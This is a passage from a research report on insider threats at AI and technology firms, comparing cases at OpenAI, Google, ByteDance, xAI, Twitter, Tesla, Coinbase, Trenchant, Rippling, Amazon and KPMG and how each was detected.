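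OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television, but the device was no longer there. Prosecutors say that at about the same time he left a bag unattended in another room, with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside.

Forlini calls the return visit a continued breakdown in security, because OpenAI says that between 30 September and 9 October it put Alfozan on leave, suspended his network access and closed parts of the office to him. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had taken these measures by 5 October. If it had, they failed. But OpenAI was also coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, and a suspect returning to a room with a new camera gives investigators useful evidence. The public facts are consistent with either a security failure or a decision to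 let him return.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He faces one charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

### A job offer from a Saudi royal

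Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. They gave no purpose for the recordings in their original complaint. Senior officials described the case as having wider importance from the start. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked it to winning the global race for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

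In an 18 October filing arguing against bail, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) describes several attempts by the royal to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. The two exchanged WhatsApp messages through 2025 and 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement.

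By itself, this looks like ordinary, if unusually well-connected, headhunting. Nothing in the published messages shows the royal asking for recordings or anything else belonging to OpenAI. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that it was a crime either way. They also warned that more serious charges might follow.

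The rest of the Saudi evidence concerns the risk that he would flee. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, with his wife and baby son. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for their first tickets and that a Saudi military official booked them another flight when the first fell through. The defence says that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she plans to come back to support her husband, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Wall Street Journal.

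The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had also offered to cover Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount. At a hearing on 19 October, the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, asked whether the offer would stand "even if I set it at $10 million" and said it seemed like a blank cheque. He kept Alfozan in custody.

### From the plea to the fight over bail

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His lawyers asked for a speedy trial, and on 17 November Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chhabria was worried the defence wasn't getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, which is made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

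A week later, on 24 November, Tse changed his mind about custody and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to put up half of the bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the other half. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or working as an agent for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors answered that Rizk was presuming, without support, that their investigation was over.

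The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to flee the country before trial, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The hearing was scheduled for 3 December. His attorney says he has complied with every condition and won't flee.

According to the same motion, as reported in Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), investigators say they found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government. Many of the recordings may contain trade secrets. Investigators say they also found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content.

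If that holds up at trial, the case is about sustained collection rather than a single device that OpenAI caught within two days. OpenAI's sweep would also have come late, because dozens of recordings running up to September suggest that someone had been recording for a while before 28 September. The report calls for some caution, though, because Focal News also says that Alfozan planted the device on 5 October, when OpenAI had already had it for five days. Even a large, well-organised archive of recordings wouldn't show who, if anyone, was meant to receive it.

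### Linwei Ding at Google

More is established about the Ding case because it has gone through a full trial. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. In March 2024, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarised the indictment, in which prosecutors dated his first secret upload to 21 May 2022.

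He copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said this got past Google's data loss prevention software, which monitors for confidential files leaving the network. By the time he stopped on 2 May 2023, he had uploaded more than 500 files. A later indictment raised the count to more than 1,000.

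The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Like algorithmic insights, they were of little use to anyone without the resources to build on them.

About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. Ding flew to China in October 2022 and stayed for nearly five months, joining meetings to raise money for the company. Potential investors heard that he was its chief technology officer and owned 20% of it. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was running it as chief executive. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

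Zhisuan openly based its pitch on Ding's job at Google. The company wrote in one document that it had experience with Google's platform and just needed to "replicate and upgrade it" for conditions in China. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and prosecutors emphasised his statement in the application that he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level.

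### How Google found him

Google did not detect the main series of uploads while it was happening. According to the full indictment, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account in early December 2023, while he was in China, and Google detected these. He told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave the company. He then signed a statement saying he had deleted any company material he held.

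He had resigned by the end of the month and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. On 29 December Google learned that in November he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. The company cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched its past network logs, where it found the year of uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January.

Security footage also showed that on days in December when Ding was in China, another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the door of a Google building, making it appear that Ding was at work. Prosecutors said that Ding had let the colleague use the badge. A person might do a small favour like this without asking what it's for, and Google had no particular reason to question the false attendance record it produced.

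Google's logs held evidence of Ding's uploads for a year and a half, but the company needed a reason to look at them. When it first had one, in early December, it accepted Ding's explanation. It changed its mind after learning about his outside business. An investigator who had known at that point in December that Ding was running a competing company would probably have interpreted his uploads very differently.

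### The verdict, and the half of it that fell

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The defence had argued that the documents didn't qualify as trade secrets, partly because Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect them, as the law requires. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

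Judge Chhabria, who will also try Alfozan, threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions on 20 August. Economic espionage and trade secret theft both involve taking trade secrets, but espionage also requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, that is the only difference between the two sets of charges. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reports that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial"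 in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

Ding's talent-programme application was the most obvious link to the Chinese state, but it wasn't enough, perhaps partly because he applied months after the main series of uploads had ended.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay a fine and a little under $190,000 to Google. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

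The trial record fits the view that Ding was a self-motivated insider better than the common view of his case as the model example of a foreign power recruiting someone inside an American AI company. He started copying files before the job-offer emails that prosecutors cited, although earlier conversations may have led up to those emails, and he later used Google's know-how to promote a company he had founded. Rongshu certainly wanted to hire him, but it is unclear whether it wanted him to bring files, and nobody established that it asked him to.

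### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a model's training. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had affected a research project, not its commercial products or its large language models.

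In a later notice to staff, ByteDance said the intern had written and altered code to attack his team's training runs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. He reportedly denied this and blamed someone else. The company sued him in a Beijing court in November 2024 for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and an apology. A few weeks later, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, gave a best-paper award to an image-generation paper on which he was first author.

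The dismissal and the lawsuit are facts, but the claim of sabotage comes from ByteDance, and the dramatic numbers are rumour. There is no suggestion that anyone outside the company encouraged him to do it.

The case still matters for this subject because, if ByteDance is right, even an intern could tamper for weeks with code that other people's training runs depended on. Someone with the same access might have been able to plant a backdoor, which would have been much harder to notice.

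### xAI's suit against a former engineer

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and worked on its Grok models. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files to a personal device on 25 July and resigned three days later. It also accused him of renaming files and deleting logs to hide the copying. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August while reviewing its security logs, and that Li then admitted in a meeting and in a handwritten statement that he had taken files.

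In early September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to secure its material. Judges grant such orders quickly, to prevent harm before they have fully heard the evidence, so the order doesn't establish that Li stole anything.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied it. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did and not any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

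Showing that a competitor recruited an insider would require evidence, beyond a job offer, that it asked for the files, encouraged the insider to copy them or knowingly used them.

### The four cases compared

| | OpenAI (Alfozan) | Google (Ding) | ByteDance (intern) | xAI (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Could enter the office, but had no authority to use the executive room | Confidential files on chips and data-centre software, through his job | Code used in his team's training runs | Confidential technical files, through his job |
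| Apparent motive | Unknown; prosecutors suggest his own business, a foreign government or both | To build his own company and career in China | Resentment over resources, says ByteDance | To take material to a new job, says xAI |
| Evidence of outside recruitment | A Saudi royal's job offers; no published request for recordings | Job offer from a Chinese start-up; no proof that it asked for files | None reported | Job offer from OpenAI; no proof that it asked for files |
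| Time to detection | About two days for the device, perhaps much longer for the recording | About 18 months from the first upload | Weeks, going by ByteDance's dates | 17 days, says xAI |
| Means of detection | Sweep of the room for bugs | A later upload, then news of his outside company | Internal investigation, with few confirmed details | Review of security logs |
| Outcome | Pleaded not guilty; trial set for January 2027 | Seven theft convictions stand; 12 months in prison minus a day | Dismissed and sued; he reportedly denied it | Civil suit and a temporary court order |

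The times to detection vary widely, and four cases are too few to establish a typical time. The sample is also skewed, because each case became public only after the company noticed something and decided to involve the police, a court or the press. The table therefore excludes any insiders who went unnoticed or whom companies quietly let go.

Three of the men seem to have been leaving for another job or another country when their employers identified them. Ding and Alfozan had booked flights, and Li had already resigned. The weeks around a departure look like a good time for a company to check its logs, and xAI found the alleged copying quickly by doing roughly that. Google would have needed to check much earlier, since Ding's main uploads ended about eight months before he resigned.

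No company in these cases has said publicly that anyone threatened the insider, and none of the cases depended on a corrupt reviewer. The closest example is the colleague who scanned Ding's badge and in effect vouched for something untrue. None of these four cases is an example of bribery that turned into extortion, though that may well have happened at an AI company.

### Has a recruited insider taken model weights?

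None of the four cases includes a charge or court finding that the insider took the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI says it has seen no sign of this so far in its case, but the investigation is still running.

Model weights have leaked through people with legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for download on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to over-enthusiasm. Neither company had been guarding those weights very closely, and there's no sign that an outsider recruited the leaker in either case.

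This offers little reassurance, because a company that lost its best model might not know, and if it did, it would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads starting in May 2022, but Google looked for them only after it heard about a pitch to investors in Beijing.

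## What do insider cases at other technology firms show?

Nobody has yet proved in court that an outsider asked an AI company's employee to steal. At other technology companies, the evidence of recruitment is much stronger and in some cases includes bank transfers, recorded meetings or a confession. The five cases below date from 2014 to 2026. The outsiders were a government, two criminal groups, a broker who sells hacking tools, and allegedly a competitor.

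### Twitter and the Saudi royal court

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so keeping important Saudis happy was part of his job. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. The appeals court's opinion, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), describes what happened next.

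Binasaker first asked for a verification badge for the prince's account. Then someone from the prince's foundation reported an impostor. Both requests were ordinary work for Abouammo. In December 2014 Binasaker met Abouammo in London, gave him a Hublot watch and talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Binasaker then emailed him a dossier on the account.

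Shortly after the London meeting, Abouammo began opening the @mujtahidd account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. He viewed the account repeatedly until February 2015, when he also looked up a second account that Binasaker had complained about. Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more transfers of $100,000 followed after Abouammo left Twitter in May.

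Nobody recovered the WhatsApp messages between them. The trial judge acknowledged there was no direct evidence that Abouammo passed on what he had looked up, but found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence.

By the time Abouammo left, the Saudis allegedly had a replacement in Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer. Abouammo later told the FBI he felt bad about having introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker. The criminal complaint, as summarised by the Nepalese news site Setopati, alleges that a go-between named Ahmed Almutairi flew Alzabarah to Washington in spring 2015. Within a week of returning to San Francisco, Alzabarah was opening private user data in bulk. He eventually accessed the data of more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 whose details Saudi police had already requested through Twitter's emergency procedure. The Saudi government thus allegedly used an insider even though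 it had an official way to request some of this data.

Middle East Eye's *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter with bribes and bling* reports that Alzabarah's activity lasted seven months, which works out at nearly 30 users a day. It ended in late 2015, after Western intelligence officials warned Twitter that the Saudis were grooming one of its employees. When managers confronted Alzabarah, he said he had been curious. They put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out of the building. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and resigned by email on the way. He later worked for the prince's foundation. He has never stood trial, so the allegations against him remain unproven.

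In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud. The judge gave him 42 months in prison. In December 2024 the appeals court upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence because the trial court had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' losses, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) reports. Abouammo left prison in June 2025. His new sentence was time served plus two years of supervised release, according to Collins's *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand* (2026).

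In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one of the six convictions, for obstruction. When FBI agents visited Abouammo's home in Seattle in 2018, he went upstairs, supposedly to fetch an invoice for the Saudi money, and spent about half an hour creating one. The deception was evident from the file's metadata. The Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have tried him for this in Washington state, where he made the invoice, not in California. Raymond (2026), in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, notes that the ruling left the other convictions in place.

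At the original sentencing, the court heard from the sister of a Red Cross worker who had run a satirical account about the Saudi government. She testified that Saudi authorities had detained him because of the account, held him in solitary confinement and tortured him, and that he had since disappeared.

### The Tesla employee who reported an offer

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada. He then flew to the United States, took the employee and some friends to Lake Tahoe, and paid for the trip. According to the FBI's complaint, he tried to stay out of the group's photographs. At the end of the trip he proposed what he called a "special project".

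The employee was to put malware on Tesla's network while Kriuchkov's group flooded the company with internet traffic to distract its security staff. The malware would copy data out, and the group would threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid. The employee would receive about $1 million in cash or bitcoin. Kriuchkov also said the group could make the attack look like the work of any colleague the employee wanted to "teach a lesson".

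The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. For the next few weeks the employee kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents listened. They arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles on 22 August. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2021, and in May a judge sentenced him to time served.

The attack never took place, so nobody knows whether Tesla's technical defences would have stopped it. The employee knew the network and, as far as Kriuchkov could tell, had agreed to help tailor the malware to it. The attack was prevented because the employee trusted the company enough to report the plot to it within days, before taking any money.

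### Coinbase's support agents

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, pays outside firms to answer customers' questions, and the firms' agents need to see customer records to do this. Criminals offered some of those agents cash to copy names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The agents didn't have passwords or control over anyone's funds, but they could see enough personal detail to help a caller pass as Coinbase.

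On 11 May 2025 the criminals emailed Coinbase demanding $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, disclosed the breach four days later and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest. The breach dated back to December 2024 and affected 69,461 people, according to Coinbase's notice to the state of Maine.

*Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that in the months before the email, Coinbase had detected support staff opening data improperly and had dismissed them. But the company concluded that these incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the ransom demand. There had been signs outside the company too. In February, an independent investigator who goes by zachxbt complained that scammers were taking tens of millions of dollars a month from Coinbase users, as Molly White recounts in her newsletter on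 the technology industry.

Part of the scheme ran through TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Former TaskUs employees said that staff in Indore, India, had caught a colleague photographing her work screen with her own phone in January. This crude method is hard for software to detect because no file leaves the network, and the company's logs would show only an agent opening customer accounts, which is routine work.

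A class-action complaint against TaskUs alleges that the criminals paid $200 per photograph. White cites reports that the agents earned less than $5,000 a year. If both figures are right, an agent could make more than a year's salary from 25 photographs. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent.

### A general manager at L3Harris Trenchant

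Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws in widely used software and builds exploits, which are tools that use those flaws to break into devices. It sells them only to the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to become Trenchant's general manager. Between April 2022 and June 2025 he stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Ex-US Defense Contractor Executive Jailed for Selling Exploits to Russia*.

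His buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Uren (2025) writes in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that the firm claims to buy exploits from their developers and resell them to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Williams seems to have approached the broker himself, under a false name. He then signed contracts that promised him further payments for technical support. Most of the recent American spies in Herbig's study also volunteered. A company that trains its staff only to recognise approaches from strangers will be unprepared for insiders who volunteer.

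Trenchant kept its exploits on a network with no connection to the internet. Prosecutors say that Williams had full access to that network because of his position, and carried the files out on a portable drive. In late 2024 the company learned that an unauthorized broker had one of its products. It put Williams in charge of the internal investigation, and he went on selling exploits. During the investigation, the company dismissed a developer whom it suspected of leaking other tools. The developer has said he was made a scapegoat.

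He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026, a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to give up $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, and property including a house, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The U.S. Treasury also sanctioned the broker.

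Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams said he was suffering from anxiety, burnout, years of depression and financial difficulties when he decided to steal. His account resembles the critical-path model, in which personal stress comes before the betrayal. But a defendant facing sentencing has good reasons to describe himself this way, and three years of contracts and deliveries don't look like a single lapse under pressure.

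### The empty channel at Rippling

Rippling and Deel sell competing software for payroll and staff management. Keith O'Brien, who managed payroll operations for Rippling in Dublin, confessed in an April 2025 affidavit to an Irish court that he had spied on Rippling for Deel.

O'Brien said that in September 2024 he was thinking of leaving Rippling and discussed his plans with Alex Bouaziz, Deel's chief executive. According to passages quoted in Newcomer's *Alleged Deel Spy Confesses to Coordinating with Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz*, Bouaziz "had an idea" that O'Brien should stay at Rippling and become a spy, and he mentioned James Bond. Reuters reports that the fee was about 5,000 euros a month. On O'Brien's account, Deel wanted him to keep his access to Rippling, since if it had wanted his skills it would have hired him when he was ready to leave.

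Rippling says the employee searched its internal systems for the word "Deel" about 23 times a day for four months, looking for customers who were thinking of switching. It says it became suspicious after a journalist asked about leaked internal messages, and then found the searches in its logs.

Rippling could tell from its logs what O'Brien had looked for, but not who had asked him to, so it set a trap. According to Entrepreneur, Rippling's general counsel wrote to three senior people at Deel and mentioned a Slack channel called "#d-defectors", where Rippling's staff supposedly discussed their contacts with Deel's customers. Nobody had ever used the channel, so an employee who went looking for it could only have heard of it through someone who had seen the letter. Rippling says O'Brien searched for it within hours.

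O'Brien locked himself in a bathroom when a court-appointed solicitor came to collect his phone in March 2025. He later admitted smashing the phone with an axe. Rippling has sued Deel for racketeering and misappropriating trade secrets, among other things. Deel denies wrongdoing and has sued Rippling in return. O'Brien has admitted his own part, but he has an interest in blaming whoever paid him, and no court has ruled on his claims about Bouaziz.

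Even so, the trap gave Rippling the kind of evidence that xAI lacked when a judge dismissed its complaint against OpenAI. Rippling had given a piece of false information only to its competitor, and that information came back through Rippling's own employee.

### Payment and value

| Insider | Payment | Value or cost | Time to discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, manager at Twitter | $300,000 and a watch he priced at $42,000 | No agreed figure | Unclear; FBI interview came nearly four years after his first lookup | FBI investigation |
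| Alzabarah, engineer at Twitter (charged, not tried) | Later got a job at the prince's foundation | No agreed figure | About 7 months | Warning from intelligence officials |
| Tesla employee (refused) | $1 million offered | Attack never happened | Days | The employee's own report |
| Coinbase support agents | Allegedly $200 a photograph | $180 million to $400 million | Up to about 5 months | Some through monitoring; the whole campaign through the ransom email |
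| Williams, general manager at Trenchant | $1.3 million | $35 million | About 2.5 years until a leak surfaced | Stolen product found with another broker |
| O'Brien, payroll manager at Rippling | About €5,000 a month, he says | No public figure | About 6 months | Logs, then a lure |

Williams received less than 4% of what the exploits were worth, based on the $35 million figure in Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025). Even the $4 million that prosecutors say he could have earned would have been about 11%. The gap at Coinbase is probably larger. At $200 a photograph, one picture for each of the 69,461 customers would have cost the criminals about $14 million, and Coinbase's lowest estimate of its own costs was nearly thirteen times that.

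These ratios are crude because the figures measure different things. Coinbase's estimate covers repairs and customer refunds, and most of that money never reached the criminals. Trenchant's figure is the company's loss, and the exploits may have been worth more or less than that to a Russian buyer. In *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found the connection between Abouammo's profit and Twitter's loss too tenuous to use one as a measure of the other. None of these figures includes the dissidents' losses.

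The insiders' illicit pay seems to have tracked their salaries more than the value of what they took. Support agents earning a few thousand dollars a year were allegedly willing to accept $200 at a time. O'Brien's fee looks like a second salary. Williams, who was already well paid, held out for seven figures. The Tesla offer doesn't fit this pattern, since $1 million is a lot for installing one piece of malware. But Kriuchkov only had to promise the money, and a criminal who plans to disappear after the attack can promise a large sum without intending to pay it.

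Higher wages would help deter bribery among the lowest-paid workers, for whom $200 is two weeks' pay. AI company staff could still be bribed, because a buyer who stands to gain tens of millions of dollars can offer more than almost any salary. Williams had one of the best-paid jobs at his company when he sold its secrets.

Seniority made more difference to what each insider could do. The criminals who targeted Coinbase needed many lookups by several agents, each of whom could see customer records and little else. When the company dismissed some agents, others remained. Williams could reach Trenchant's most sensitive products on his own, and when the company noticed a leak, he could steer the investigation. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are a data rater at an outside firm and a head of research. A bribed rater could do limited damage, though an attacker might be able to afford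 dozens of them. A head of research might also be the person the company asks to investigate a suspicious training run.

### How the schemes came to light

Twitter's and Rippling's logs both held clear evidence of misuse while it was going on. A Twitter engineer was opening nearly 30 strangers' accounts a day, and a Rippling payroll manager was searching for a competitor's name 23 times a day. Both patterns should have stood out, but Twitter looked properly only after a prompt from intelligence officials, and Rippling only after one from a journalist. Google's experience with Linwei Ding was similar. Logs are excellent for proving a case once a company has a suspect, but companies have a much poorer record of using them to find one.

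Coinbase's monitoring worked better, because it caught individual agents before the company received any outside tip. But Coinbase still treated them as separate offenders. If an investigator had asked each dismissed agent who was paying them and compared the answers, the company might have recognised the campaign by winter.

In three of the cases, the buyers or their customers did much to expose the scheme. The criminals in the Coinbase case had to reveal themselves to extort the company. One of Trenchant's products turned up with a broker who wasn't supposed to have it, which is a risk for anyone who sells to a reseller. If Rippling's account is right, someone at Deel gave O'Brien the name of the fake channel after Rippling's lawyer had mentioned it.

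An intelligence service that wanted an AI company's training methods for its own country's laboratories could avoid these mistakes. It would have no reason to demand a ransom or resell the methods, and it could treat a surprising letter from the company's lawyer with suspicion. The Saudi operation at Twitter came closest to this pattern. In that case the warning came from other governments' intelligence agencies, which an AI company can't count on.

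### The cases nobody knows about

Kriuchkov tried to reassure the Tesla employee by claiming that his group had planted malware at several companies with the help of insiders, and that its first recruit was still working for the victim three and a half years later. He may have invented all of this to win the employee over. But if the claims were true, those insiders are missing from every list of known cases, including this one, and we know about the claims only because the employee reported him.

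This is a selection effect, like the one that skews the AI companies' cases, so no one can work out the rate of recruitment from known cases alone. Suppose ten recruited insiders at technology companies come to light in some period. The total would be about twenty if companies discover half of all recruited insiders, but about two hundred if they discover one in twenty.

The effect also distorts comparisons between defences. In a hypothetical set of 100 operations, 80 are careless and 20 are careful, and log reviews expose 40 of the careless ones and one of the careful ones. The reviews miss 19 of the 20 careful operations, but anyone who studied only the 41 known cases would see that logs had worked every time and might reasonably conclude that they were the best protection available. The same reasoning applies to lures, bug sweeps and employees' reports.

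For a related reason, recorded times to discovery understate how long insiders go undetected. A scheme that began in 2023 and will last ten years hasn't been discovered yet, so the tables can include only shorter schemes from that year. Williams's two and a half years before the first sign of a leak is therefore better read as evidence that a well-placed insider can last that long than as an upper limit.

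The Tesla case doesn't establish that most employees would refuse a similar offer and report it. A refusal becomes public only if the employee reports it and the company goes to the police, so there is no way to tell how many other people turned down such an offer and kept quiet, or accepted it.

Failures are easier to learn from, because a single case is enough to prove that a defence can fail, however many other cases remain undiscovered. Trenchant's isolated network didn't stop a general manager who had full access to it, and its internal investigation couldn't be trusted while he was in charge.

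## Have reviewers and auditors been bribed or pressured before?

Most of the insiders described so far took information out of a company. A corrupt reviewer may instead approve something they should refuse, or warn the people they are about to inspect. There are well-documented cases at an online marketplace, an accounting regulator, a free software project and an aircraft manufacturer. Only the marketplace case involved cash bribes. The others involved jobs, nagging and ordinary pressure from a boss, which are harder to recognise as corruption.

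### Amazon: buying an approval

Outside merchants sell goods through Amazon's website, and Amazon suspends them if, for example, customers report a dangerous product or the merchant fakes reviews. A suspended merchant can appeal to Amazon's staff. In September 2020 a grand jury in Seattle indicted six people for conspiring to bribe Amazon employees and contractors who could influence decisions about suspensions and appeals. Most of the six worked as consultants to merchants, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020).

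Prosecutors said the group had paid more than $100,000 to at least ten insiders since 2017. In return, the insiders reinstated dietary supplements that Amazon had suspended after safety complaints, and household electronics that it had flagged as flammable. Some helped write a merchant's appeal and then approved it themselves, so the file would have looked like that of any other appeal. They also used their access to suspend rival merchants' accounts, and explained enough about Amazon's algorithms for the consultants to flood rivals' listings with fake bad reviews.

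The reinstated merchants and products went on to earn over $100 million in sales, or about $1,000 for every dollar of bribes. The ratio is rough because the sales and bribe totals are both minimums, and sales aren't profit. It still explains why merchants were willing to pay, since a suspended merchant earns nothing on Amazon and one employee's decision could restore the whole business.

Former employees did much of the recruiting. Prosecutors allege that Nishad Kunju took bribes as a support worker in Hyderabad, then became a consultant and bribed his former colleagues. Rohit Kadimisetty, another former employee, pleaded guilty in 2021 and received 10 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. The US tax agency, the IRS (2022), describes him as a middleman who passed merchants' requests to staff in India and negotiated the price. Kunju had not yet answered the charges in court when Kadimisetty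 was sentenced.

Amazon fired some of Kadimisetty's contacts in 2018, and he left the scheme late that year. The others in the scheme continued until 2020. Similarly, when Coinbase dismissed individual support agents, the criminals used other agents.

Low pay probably made the bribes more attractive to the support staff, but the consultants also approached workers who were not badly paid. According to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine*, Ephraim Rosenberg paid one employee in Seattle more than $18,000 for confidential information.

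### KPMG: hiring the inspectors

Accounting firms check the accounts of public companies, and in the United States a regulator called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks the accounting firms. Each year it picks a sample of a firm's audits to inspect. It keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspection, because a firm that knew which audits had been picked could fix problems in those and ignore the rest.

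KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, did badly in these inspections in 2014. The following year it hired an official from the regulator's inspections division, who copied confidential files before he left. In his first days at KPMG, his superiors asked him which audits the regulator planned to inspect. Prosecutors said that one of them told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

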